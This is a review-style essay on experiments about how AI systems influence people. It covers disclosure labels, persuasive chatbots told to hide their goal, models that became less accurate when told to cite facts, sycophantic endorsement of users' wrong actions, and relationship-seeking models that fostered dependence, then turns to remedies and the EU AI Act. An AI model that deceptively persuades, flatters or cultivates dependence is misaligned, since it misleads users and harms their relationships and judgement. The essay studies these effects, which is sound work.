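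### Knowing what the AI is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group a card that also disclosed the chatbot's instructions to change participants' opinions. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. As well as being less persuaded, these people argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative, felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign that supposedly ran it.

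The card contained several pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Some people may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds after a card told them it would try. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, but their method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the average, which can make the effect look more consistent than it is. The overall reduction is still large, and much larger than any effect of the label alone.

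In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct it. Some participants first read a warning that the system's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop. People who read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, and trusted AI chatbots less afterwards. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than a general notice that AI systems have biases which companies try to correct.

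DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people harder to influence but did not make them better judges of what they read. ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most academic economists hold, so the warnings left more people mistaken. Among those who began with a firm misconception, 34% gave it up completely in the group without a warning, compared with 22% in the group with the strongest warning.

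### Noticing the effect on oneself

People's awareness of an AI's effect on them is harder to study, because researchers must compare what happened to people with what they think happened. Experiments with writing assistants come closest to making this comparison. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers set it to favour social media for half of this group and to criticise it for the other half.

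People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted people's opinions slightly, by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable one and 0.19 for the critical one. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

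Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the AI's influence. They were probably often unaware of the slant the researchers had built into it, but it is less certain that they were unaware of its effect on them. A ten-point difference in the survey could arise if only one person in ten changed their answer, in which case most people who denied being influenced would have been right. To show that someone is unaware of an effect, researchers need to know that the person's own opinion changed.

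*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, that measured opinions beforehand. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those whose AI assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without AI. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Their views shifted less, so the information in the suggestions can't explain all of the assistant's effect.

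About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted as well. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who accepted none probably already leaned against the AI's position. That makes their shift towards it more striking.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not. Most people who used the assistant thought its suggestions were balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards.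 Neither message significantly reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, as saying that "nothing helped". But because the participants were split into several groups, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

Williams-Ceci suggests that people may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, or infer what they think from reading it back. Either would help explain why the warnings failed, because a writer who discounts the assistant still has her own essay in front of her and believes she wrote it freely.

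Knowing a lot about AI may not make people better at noticing its effects. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance more confidently but less accurately.

### Why some warnings work

By contrast, warnings worked in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where telling people how often a fictitious diagnostic AI was wrong made them follow fewer of its mistakes. A second experiment replaced the figure with a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make errors. On the tissue samples that the AI always got wrong, people who read this warning made errors about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. When they later classified similar samples without the AI, their error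 rate was still about half that of the other group.

The wording of the warning about the diagnostic AI can't easily explain why it worked, because it was as general as the messages Williams-Ceci and colleagues used. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* reproduces a passage in which they compare those messages to ChatGPT's brief notice that it can make mistakes. But people who doubted the diagnostic AI could look at the cells and see the right answer, while someone writing about fracking has nothing comparable to check and may not know which of her thoughts came from the assistant.

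Warnings may therefore work only when people have a way to correct for the influence, either because they can check the evidence themselves, as with the cells, or because they have been told which way the system is pushing, as with the cards about persuasive intent and party bias. This is a conjecture, since the experiments differ in many other ways. Being able to check the evidence is also not always enough. Reminders to verify did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator, where checking the gauges meant neglecting the joystick. Even with the tissue samples, a third experiment found that people who had read the warning made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

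### What the results imply for each account

The labelling experiments weaken the invisibility account where the influence comes from text that people can read and judge. Many of the participants in the experiments by Gallegos and Boissin and colleagues believed that a human was addressing them, and learning that it was an AI made no clear difference to its influence. The account is still plausible for rankings and feeds, because Daniel can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, but he can't tell what the order of a list means unless he knows how it was produced. But the label "ranked by AI" would do little to help him correct for the ranking's influence. It would help him more to know, for example, that the software favours long CVs.

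Automation bias is compatible with every result on labels, because it allows deference to rise, fall or stay the same. The evidence supports it only where people's reliance follows what they have learned about a system's accuracy, as it did with the diagnostic AI. It explains the results on writing assistants less well. Someone who accepts none of the suggestions has not followed an automated aid, and she has no instrument reading to overlook when she writes about a question such as whether social media is good for society.

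Relational accounts correctly predict that AI systems will influence people who know they are dealing with AI. But Boissin and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style, and this made no significant difference either, so facts and arguments probably accounted for most of the persuasion. Ballot and colleagues expected an AI label to increase persuasion because people have weaker social responses to machines, but the label reduced it. Labels can test relational accounts only if defenders of those accounts predict the direction of the effect in advance.

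Flattery provides a more direct test because it need not contain any information. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Even people who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance felt better about themselves than people who received neutral feedback, and they rated the computer as more competent. A relational account predicts this, but the politeness experiment from the same research group failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on the flattery result until someone repeats it with a current chatbot. Knowledge may also reduce a social effect without removing it. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard, but less so when a label identifies it as AI.

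### An experiment that would separate the accounts

None of these experiments varies disclosure, persona and accuracy together. Boissin and colleagues crossed the label with the chatbot's style, but the chatbot always argued against the participant's belief with facts and evidence. The credibility study in The Debrief crossed the label with accuracy but did not use a persona. Yan and colleagues gave their AI teammates different personas without disclosing them.

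The test of Robin's manner proposed for relational accounts could be extended to cover all three. Panel members would again list their doubts privately and then discuss the applicants with a brisk or a gentle Robin. Robin would also make recommendations, half of them right. Some panels would get no notice, some a general notice that AI may take part, and some a label on Robin. The rest would get the label and an explanation that panels tend to raise fewer objections when Robin is brisk. These four conditions correspond to no awareness and the three kinds of awareness. The researchers would record which recommendations each panel accepted and how many of the listed doubts its members posted.

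| | Effect of labelling Robin | Effect of Robin's manner once people know it is software |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Panels accept more or fewer recommendations, depending on what members think of AI | None, unless it makes Robin seem more or less accurate |
| Algorithmic invisibility | Panels accept fewer wrong recommendations and post more doubts | Smaller than before |
| Relational accounts | Little change in the number of doubts posted | About as large as before |

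Suppose again that members post seven of their ten doubts with a gentle Robin and four with a brisk one, but without a label. If adding the label closes that gap, Robin's manner influenced members because they didn't know about the AI. Knowing about it doesn't protect them if the gap stays the same. The panels that also get the explanation would show whether awareness of effect protects them any better.

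The accuracy of the recommendations has to vary because a label that reduces deference is not always an improvement. If Robin is right 90% of the time and a label lowers acceptance of good and bad recommendations alike from 80% to 60%, then out of every 100 recommendations the panel rejects 18 more good ones and 2 more bad ones. A useful label would mainly reduce acceptance of the bad ones. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* used only texts that a nutritional scientist had screened for quality, and acknowledges that effects on trust could be larger for poor information.

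The main obstacle is sample size. Gallegos and colleagues needed about 1,070 people to compare the AI label with the human one to within roughly 1.8 points. Testing whether a label's effect depends on persona means estimating a difference between two differences, which takes four times as many people for the same precision, or about 4,300. Testing whether that also depends on accuracy multiplies the number by four again, to about 17,000. Experiments in which people work in panels would need even more, because members of the same panel influence one another. Researchers could reasonably begin by varying only disclosure and persona, using recommendations that are all wrong, and then repeat the experiment with correct ones if the label helps.

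## Whether content or social manner carries the influence

Boissin and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a human-like style made no significant difference to how much it changed people's beliefs. This finding is a serious problem for relational accounts. If AI systems influence people mainly through the answers and arguments they supply, warmth and persona may add very little, and Ines may have stopped posting because Robin's questions were good.

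Content here means the facts, arguments and verdicts in a reply, and manner means its tone, warmth and persona. Evidence that content influences people does not by itself show automation bias, because someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has made no error.

### Facts in political conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to persuade people of a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared participants' agreement with the position, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group.

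Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values, or imitate "deep canvassing", in which campaigners hold long, non-judgemental conversations with voters. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. The moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

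Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training. Personalisation mattered much less. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

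The extra claims were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and would make 22 claims per conversation instead of about six. Around 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, or six or seven false claims per conversation instead of one.

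At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about five of the extra 6.5 points. But this assumes that the claims caused the persuasion, and the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that cites a lot of evidence also sounds like an expert. People can hardly check 22 claims in nine minutes, so some may have responded to the impression of expertise, which would be closer to overtrust than to being convinced by an argument.

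Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A nine-minute conversation has room for more claims and for answers to a person's objections, which could help explain the difference, though a defender of relational accounts might attribute it to social contact.

### Debunking without the friendly framing

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many researchers had thought evidence could do little to change such beliefs. But the AI model was also patient and polite, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral, so the evidence might not have been what changed the participants' minds.

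Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by removing features of the original conversation one at a time. Their two experiments had 1,290 and 903 participants, who all began by describing a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it.

| Version | Experiment | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | First | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | First | 9.1 |
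| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | First | 11.6 |
| AI's replies were about half as long | First | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | First | 3.8 |
| Original conversation | Second | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | Second | 1.4 |

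Only removing the evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The AI could still sympathise, tell stories and say the theory was false, but this achieved at most about a third of the original effect. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, even though it allowed no back-and-forth to build rapport.

The results are less conclusive about the social features. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the original effect. The data don't rule out that presenting the conversation as a debate reduced the effect by up to 3.6 points. The debate framing changed what participants expected but not the AI's instructions, so the AI may have been just as courteous as before.

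The result for people who knew the AI's aim seems to conflict with the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive instructions halved its effect. Costello and colleagues consider a reduction that large very unlikely in their own experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure card also quoted an instruction to conceal the goal, which may have put people off more than the goal itself.

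The shorter replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At Hackenburg and colleagues' rate of 0.3 points per claim, this should have made them about 2.5 points less effective. But they were an estimated 2.7 points more effective, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective. Political opinions and conspiracy beliefs may not respond to claims at the same rate. The number of claims may also matter less when, as here, they address the reasons a person has given.

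These experiments also count against overtrust as the main explanation. Costello and colleagues pooled data from three experiments, with 2,594 people in total, and found that the AI changed beliefs more among those who trusted AI. But even people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the mean) moved 10.7 points further than similar people in the control groups.

### The same arguments with greetings and emojis

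*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied a chatbot's manner while keeping its arguments the same. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. The chatbot then used prepared arguments to claim that the experts had exaggerated those risks. With half the participants it was warm, adding greetings, emojis and praise for their questions. With half of the warm group and half of the rest, it explained the arguments through analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies.

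The plain chatbot, which had neither warmth nor personal analogies, reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either one alone made the chatbot about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. The experiment was too small to detect effects of this size reliably, so it is uncertain whether warmth made the chatbot less persuasive, but there is no sign that warmth helped.

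The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to people's decisions either. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their experiment can't show this because the chatbot spoke last and answered questions, while the experts did neither. A human critic with the same advantages might have changed as many decisions.

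The warmth in this experiment was also superficial. The experiment added "Great question" and some emojis to a neutral chatbot that participants already rated 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, which is a weaker test than replacing a brisk Robin with a gentle one.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tested a more substantial kind of warmth using three exercise-coaching chatbots that were meant to differ only in empathy. Thirteen people used them over six weeks. Participants had trouble telling the chatbots apart and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with larger increases in daily steps and faster growth in the intention to follow the advice. Thirteen people are too few to establish an effect on exercise, but the mismatch between ratings and behavior is a reason not to judge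 the influence of manner by asking people which chatbot they prefer.

Liking may also be unnecessary for influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a chatbot tuned to shift people's moral judgements with a control chatbot, and reports no significant difference in how much participants liked the two or how convincing they found them.

### A verdict in two tones

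Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to study the effects of such replies.

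In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from an online forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They didn't see that judgement, but read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an endorsing or critical chatbot over eight rounds.

| Effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on a seven-point scale | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
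|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.0 and +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.5 and −1.0 | −0.5 |

People who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person involved. In these messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. In both the first imagined-dispute experiment and the live chats, people trusted the endorsing AI 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

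The AI affected how people meant to treat someone else, but this may not be strong evidence for relational accounts. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied the tone of the replies. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping the same content. The friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the experiment could have missed an effect of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, but not one as large as the effect of the verdict.

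Automation bias, in the broad sense of over-relying on an automated system, therefore explains much of this harm. The AI gave the wrong verdict on a dispute, and people accepted it even though they knew the facts. The result is relational only in that someone else is left without an apology.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, because they found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in people's willingness to apologise came from endorsement lowering it and how much from criticism raising it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral AI, which presents several views without taking sides. It reports that sycophantic AI makes people's dealings with one another feel harder and less rewarding over time. A relational account fits this change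 better, since accepting a wrong answer can't easily explain it. But the sycophantic AI in these studies affirmed people's views and reasoning, so the influence may still have come from what it told them rather than its tone.

### Is flattery content or manner?

Flattery can be a matter of content or of social manner. "You were right not to invite her" is a claim that may be false, and someone who believes it has a reason not to apologise, whereas "Great question" conveys almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues tested the first kind and found that it changed people's judgements. The praise in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was of the second kind and did not make the chatbot more persuasive.

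*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, the two types differed by 2.2 standard deviations in uncritical agreement and 1.9 in obsequiousness, but only about 0.5 in excitement. Agreement is mainly content, excitement is mainly manner, and obsequiousness is harder to classify because a fawning reply usually praises something in particular.

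Researchers could separate the influence of content from that of social manner by telling people in advance that the chatbot endorses everyone. Its verdict would then carry no information about their own case. If people still became less willing to apologise, being affirmed must have some influence of its own. Fogg and Nass's 1997 flattery experiment used this approach, but it measured how people felt about themselves and the computer, not how they treated someone else.

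In real products, the two kinds of flattery tend to occur together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery separately and found that instructing a chatbot to be more sycophantic increased both in every task. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows that training for warmth can also change content. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the instructions for producing warmer replies required preserving every factual detail. A company that wants only a friendlier tone may therefore end up with a chatbot that gives worse advice. Experiments that hold content fixed, like the one by Yazan and colleagues, leave out this indirect effect of manner.

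### A month with a friendlier model

The best evidence that social manner carries the influence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk also led an earlier paper on socioaffective alignment, which argued that bonds with AI could change what people want. To test how such bonds form, the researchers made five versions of the AI model Llama 3.1 by adjusting its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, talked about itself and took a personal interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking one was cold and formal.

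The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

Over the four weeks, relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than relationship-avoiding ones. On 100-point scales, people felt about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and 10 points better understood, and they saw the AI as 14 points more like a friend than a tool. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 6 points higher. But people rated the two kinds of version about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points and a 95% interval of about two points either way.

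The helpfulness result is the hardest for a content account to explain, because people became more attached to a system they found no more helpful. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people rated the endorsing replies as higher in quality, so they could have wanted to return because they thought they had received good advice.

They also enjoyed it less over time. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues compare this to patterns of dependence, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate may exaggerate the risk from warmth, because the relationship-avoiding version was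 deliberately made colder than usual. Across all versions, 23% of participants showed the pattern.

Most of these measures also rely on self-reports. To test behaviour, the researchers let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Overall, 44% did, and the average rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

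The attachment brought no measurable benefit to wellbeing. After a month, people had much the same emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) whether they had used a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding version. Their social health (loneliness and contact with others) did not differ significantly either.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or government policy. Emotional topics increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, whereas a relationship-seeking manner increased it by only 2.7. Reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The versions of the model also differed somewhat in content, since a model that describes its own feelings says different things from one that doesn't, so the experiment shows that relationship-seeking behaviour creates attachment,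 but not that tone alone would.

### One conversation or many

The two sides of this dispute often measure different things. Hackenburg, Costello and Yazan and their colleagues measured what people thought after one conversation, while Kirk and colleagues measured attachment over four weeks. Content could therefore matter most for opinions and social manner for attachment.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of influence develop at different speeds. An argument can change someone's mind in a few minutes, while a bond seems to need repeated contact. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained a month later. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship after a month.

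A chatbot's manner might also add to its influence by keeping people talking. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a survey would choose to have long political discussions full of facts. A chatbot that people miss when it is gone would have more chances to persuade them, even if its warmth made none of its arguments stronger. Researchers could test this by having people use a warm or a cold model for a month, then having both models present identical arguments on a new subject. They would need to record both how far people's opinions move and how long they choose to keep talking.

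For now, ordinary persuasion explains the changes in political opinions and conspiracy beliefs better than any of the three accounts. Automation bias better explains why people accept a chatbot's wrong verdict on their own behaviour, because they know enough about the dispute to question it. Relational accounts best explain why people see an AI system as a friend, miss it and want more companionship from AI without finding it more helpful. Algorithmic invisibility explains little here, since most participants knew they were dealing with AI.

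None of these experiments covers Ines's situation, because each participant dealt with the AI alone. If Robin stopped her from posting without changing her mind, an experiment on persuasion would record no effect.

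## What each account recommends, and what the law requires

Daniel's vote and Ines's silence need different remedies. The hospital would counter automation bias by changing how panel members reach their decisions, and invisibility by telling them about the software. On a relational account, it would look first at how Robin behaves in the thread. Researchers have tested some of these remedies and only proposed others, and lawmakers have not always chosen the ones with the best evidence.

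### Deciding before the advice arrives

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a problem before they can rely on advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. One version of the AI tool made people decide first, then let them revise their choice after seeing the advice. Another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

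Later results are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the system's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. A general drop in reliance helps only if the advice is bad often enough. On formal requirements, the hospital's software is right about 90 applicants in 100, while Daniel is right about 75. A procedure that only made him stick to his first answer would therefore add errors.

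Showing advice only on request may also do little. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film details, the AI's mostly wrong answers lowered accuracy almost as much when people had to request them as when they appeared automatically. But the task relied on memory, and thinking harder rarely helps people remember details such as the colour of a team's uniform. Forcing people to think should work better when the evidence is in front of them, as it is when they read an applicant's CV.

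Accountability also has some experimental support. In the flight simulator, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. The hospital's personnel office instead demands a justification only from panellists who depart from the software's score, which makes agreement the easy option. It could ask for a reason for every vote, or check a sample of votes against the CVs whether or not they matched the software. Jovchevski and colleagues note some scepticism about accountability, citing 1989 research by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger in which people who expected to justify their judgements gave more weight to both useful and irrelevant details.

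### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to slow people down when they read a recommendation. The first, a reflection machine, asks questions about another system's output, such as why the system made this recommendation, what it may have overlooked and whether another interpretation is possible. Before voting, Daniel might have to explain why the second applicant deserved such a high score.

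People could come to defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because the machine asks questions rather than supplying facts. But a question can imply that the person answering it is wrong. Robin also asks questions, and Ines stopped posting after its third reply. A reflection machine might help Daniel if it questioned the ranking, but one that questioned every objection to the ranking could have the same effect that Robin had on Ines.

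Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection takes time, which some decisions don't allow, and that people may learn to type whatever gets them past the question. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the person has written, but accept that exchanges between people and the tool could still become routine over months.

Their second tool is the defeater, a signal within a decision-support system that gives the user a reason to doubt its output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on how the system reached its recommendation, for example by warning Daniel that the software does not check registration. A rebutting defeater presents evidence against the recommendation itself, for example by highlighting the gap in the applicant's CV.

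Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters more suitable for countering automation bias. That seems right when someone has not looked at the evidence. But Daniel had already seen the gap, so highlighting it would add little, though it might give him the confidence to mention it. Learning that the software never checks registration would remove his reason for deferring. And a system that can detect and highlight the gap shouldn't rank the applicant second.

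Too many defeaters could overload people or lead them to ignore the warnings. Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number to further research and do not test whether either tool reduces errors.

### Notices, labels and explanations

The obvious remedy for invisibility is to tell people about the algorithm. For chatbots and other interactive systems, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend a plain statement at the start of a conversation and, where appropriate, a label that stays on the screen. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement that services on a website use AI. A general statement gives people awareness of presence, but the Commission wants them to know which interactions involve AI. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", when people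 see so many notices that they stop reading them.

Even a label that people notice may not change much, since AI-written arguments have mostly been about as persuasive with labels as without them. An explanation should be more useful than a label for a ranking, because it can tell people how to correct for the way the software ranks items, though the evidence for this is thin. Facebook users corrected some mistaken beliefs about friends after FeedVis showed them what the feed had left out, but that study had no comparison group.

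Explanations can also make automation bias worse. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2023 research by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more. If the hospital explains its ranking, Daniel may find the software more impressive and follow it more closely.

### Changing the AI system's manner

The best evidence for relational remedies comes from Yan and colleagues, who studied 905 people in three-member groups that chatted online for ten minutes. Some groups were entirely human, and others had one or two AI members. Supportive AIs encouraged people and built consensus, while contrarian ones challenged and questioned them. Outside raters judged the quality of the discussions. Contrarian AIs lowered both that quality and psychological safety, while supportive ones improved quality without affecting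 safety.

One rule could therefore be that an AI teammate is supportive by default, and contrarian only if the group asks. But a panel that is about to interview an unregistered nurse already agrees too much, and a discussion that people rate more highly can still end in a bad decision. Training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic. The panel needs an AI that welcomes people's objections and is critical of the software's ranking. Yan and colleagues included groups with one supportive and one contrarian AI, but they did not test an AI that combined the two manners in this way.

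A limit on tone alone may not be enough. In the study, the emotional and relational language in the AI's messages explained part of its effect on discussion quality but little of its effect on psychological safety. If Robin used softer words but still challenged every doubt, Ines might be just as quiet. This is uncertain because the researchers measured language with word categories, which can miss much of a message's tone.

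A more flexible approach is to match the persona to the task. This follows from Earp and colleagues' argument that people judge an AI system by its role. Robin might reasonably be more challenging while the panel drafts interview questions than when a new colleague raises a doubt. Such a rule would need evidence that the same persona helps with one task and harms another. Yan and colleagues used analytical, ethical and creative tasks, but their main conclusions about the two personas are general.

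As well as measuring a panel's accuracy, hospitals could survey its members anonymously about whether they felt able to disagree and whether they kept any doubts to themselves. This would help because the hiring record doesn't show objections that nobody posted. Yan and colleagues used a survey of psychological safety to compare groups. A hospital's survey would be a remedy only if someone changed Robin's settings when the scores fell.

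| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Tested; reduces overreliance but can also reduce use of good advice |
| Accountability for accuracy | Tested; fewer omission and commission errors in a simulator |
| Reflection machines and defeaters | Proposed for automation bias; effect on errors not established |
| AI labels | Tested; usually little effect on persuasion |
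| Explanations of a ranking | Partly tested; can correct beliefs, but explanations of advice can increase deference |
| A supportive default manner | Personas tested in short chats, but not as a workplace rule |
| Matching persona to task | Proposed |
| Monitoring psychological safety | Used in research, but not tested as a remedy |

### Article 14 and the duty to stay aware

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2026, sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously threaten people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among them. Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed, to make effective human oversight possible.

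According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must currently be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 14(4)(b) adds that they must be able to keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, a tendency it calls automation bias. Automation bias is the only one of the three accounts that the article names.

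Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say this is, as far as they know, the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. They object that the act names no other bias, although people can also reject good advice. A provider might comply by making users so suspicious that they overrule the system too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have accepted this risk because it prefers human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines, but an applicant whom the panel wrongly rejects might not share that preference.

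Another problem is that the duty falls only on providers. They control the design and instructions, but the hospital decided that Daniel had forty minutes for the whole list. The act separately requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should therefore share the duty to make people aware of automation bias.

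Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look for suspiciously fast decisions in the system's records. There is also often no agreed right answer. In an example they borrow from other researchers, a provider considers its hiring software fair if the selection rate for minority groups is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A human overseer could still judge the result fair, especially since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal.

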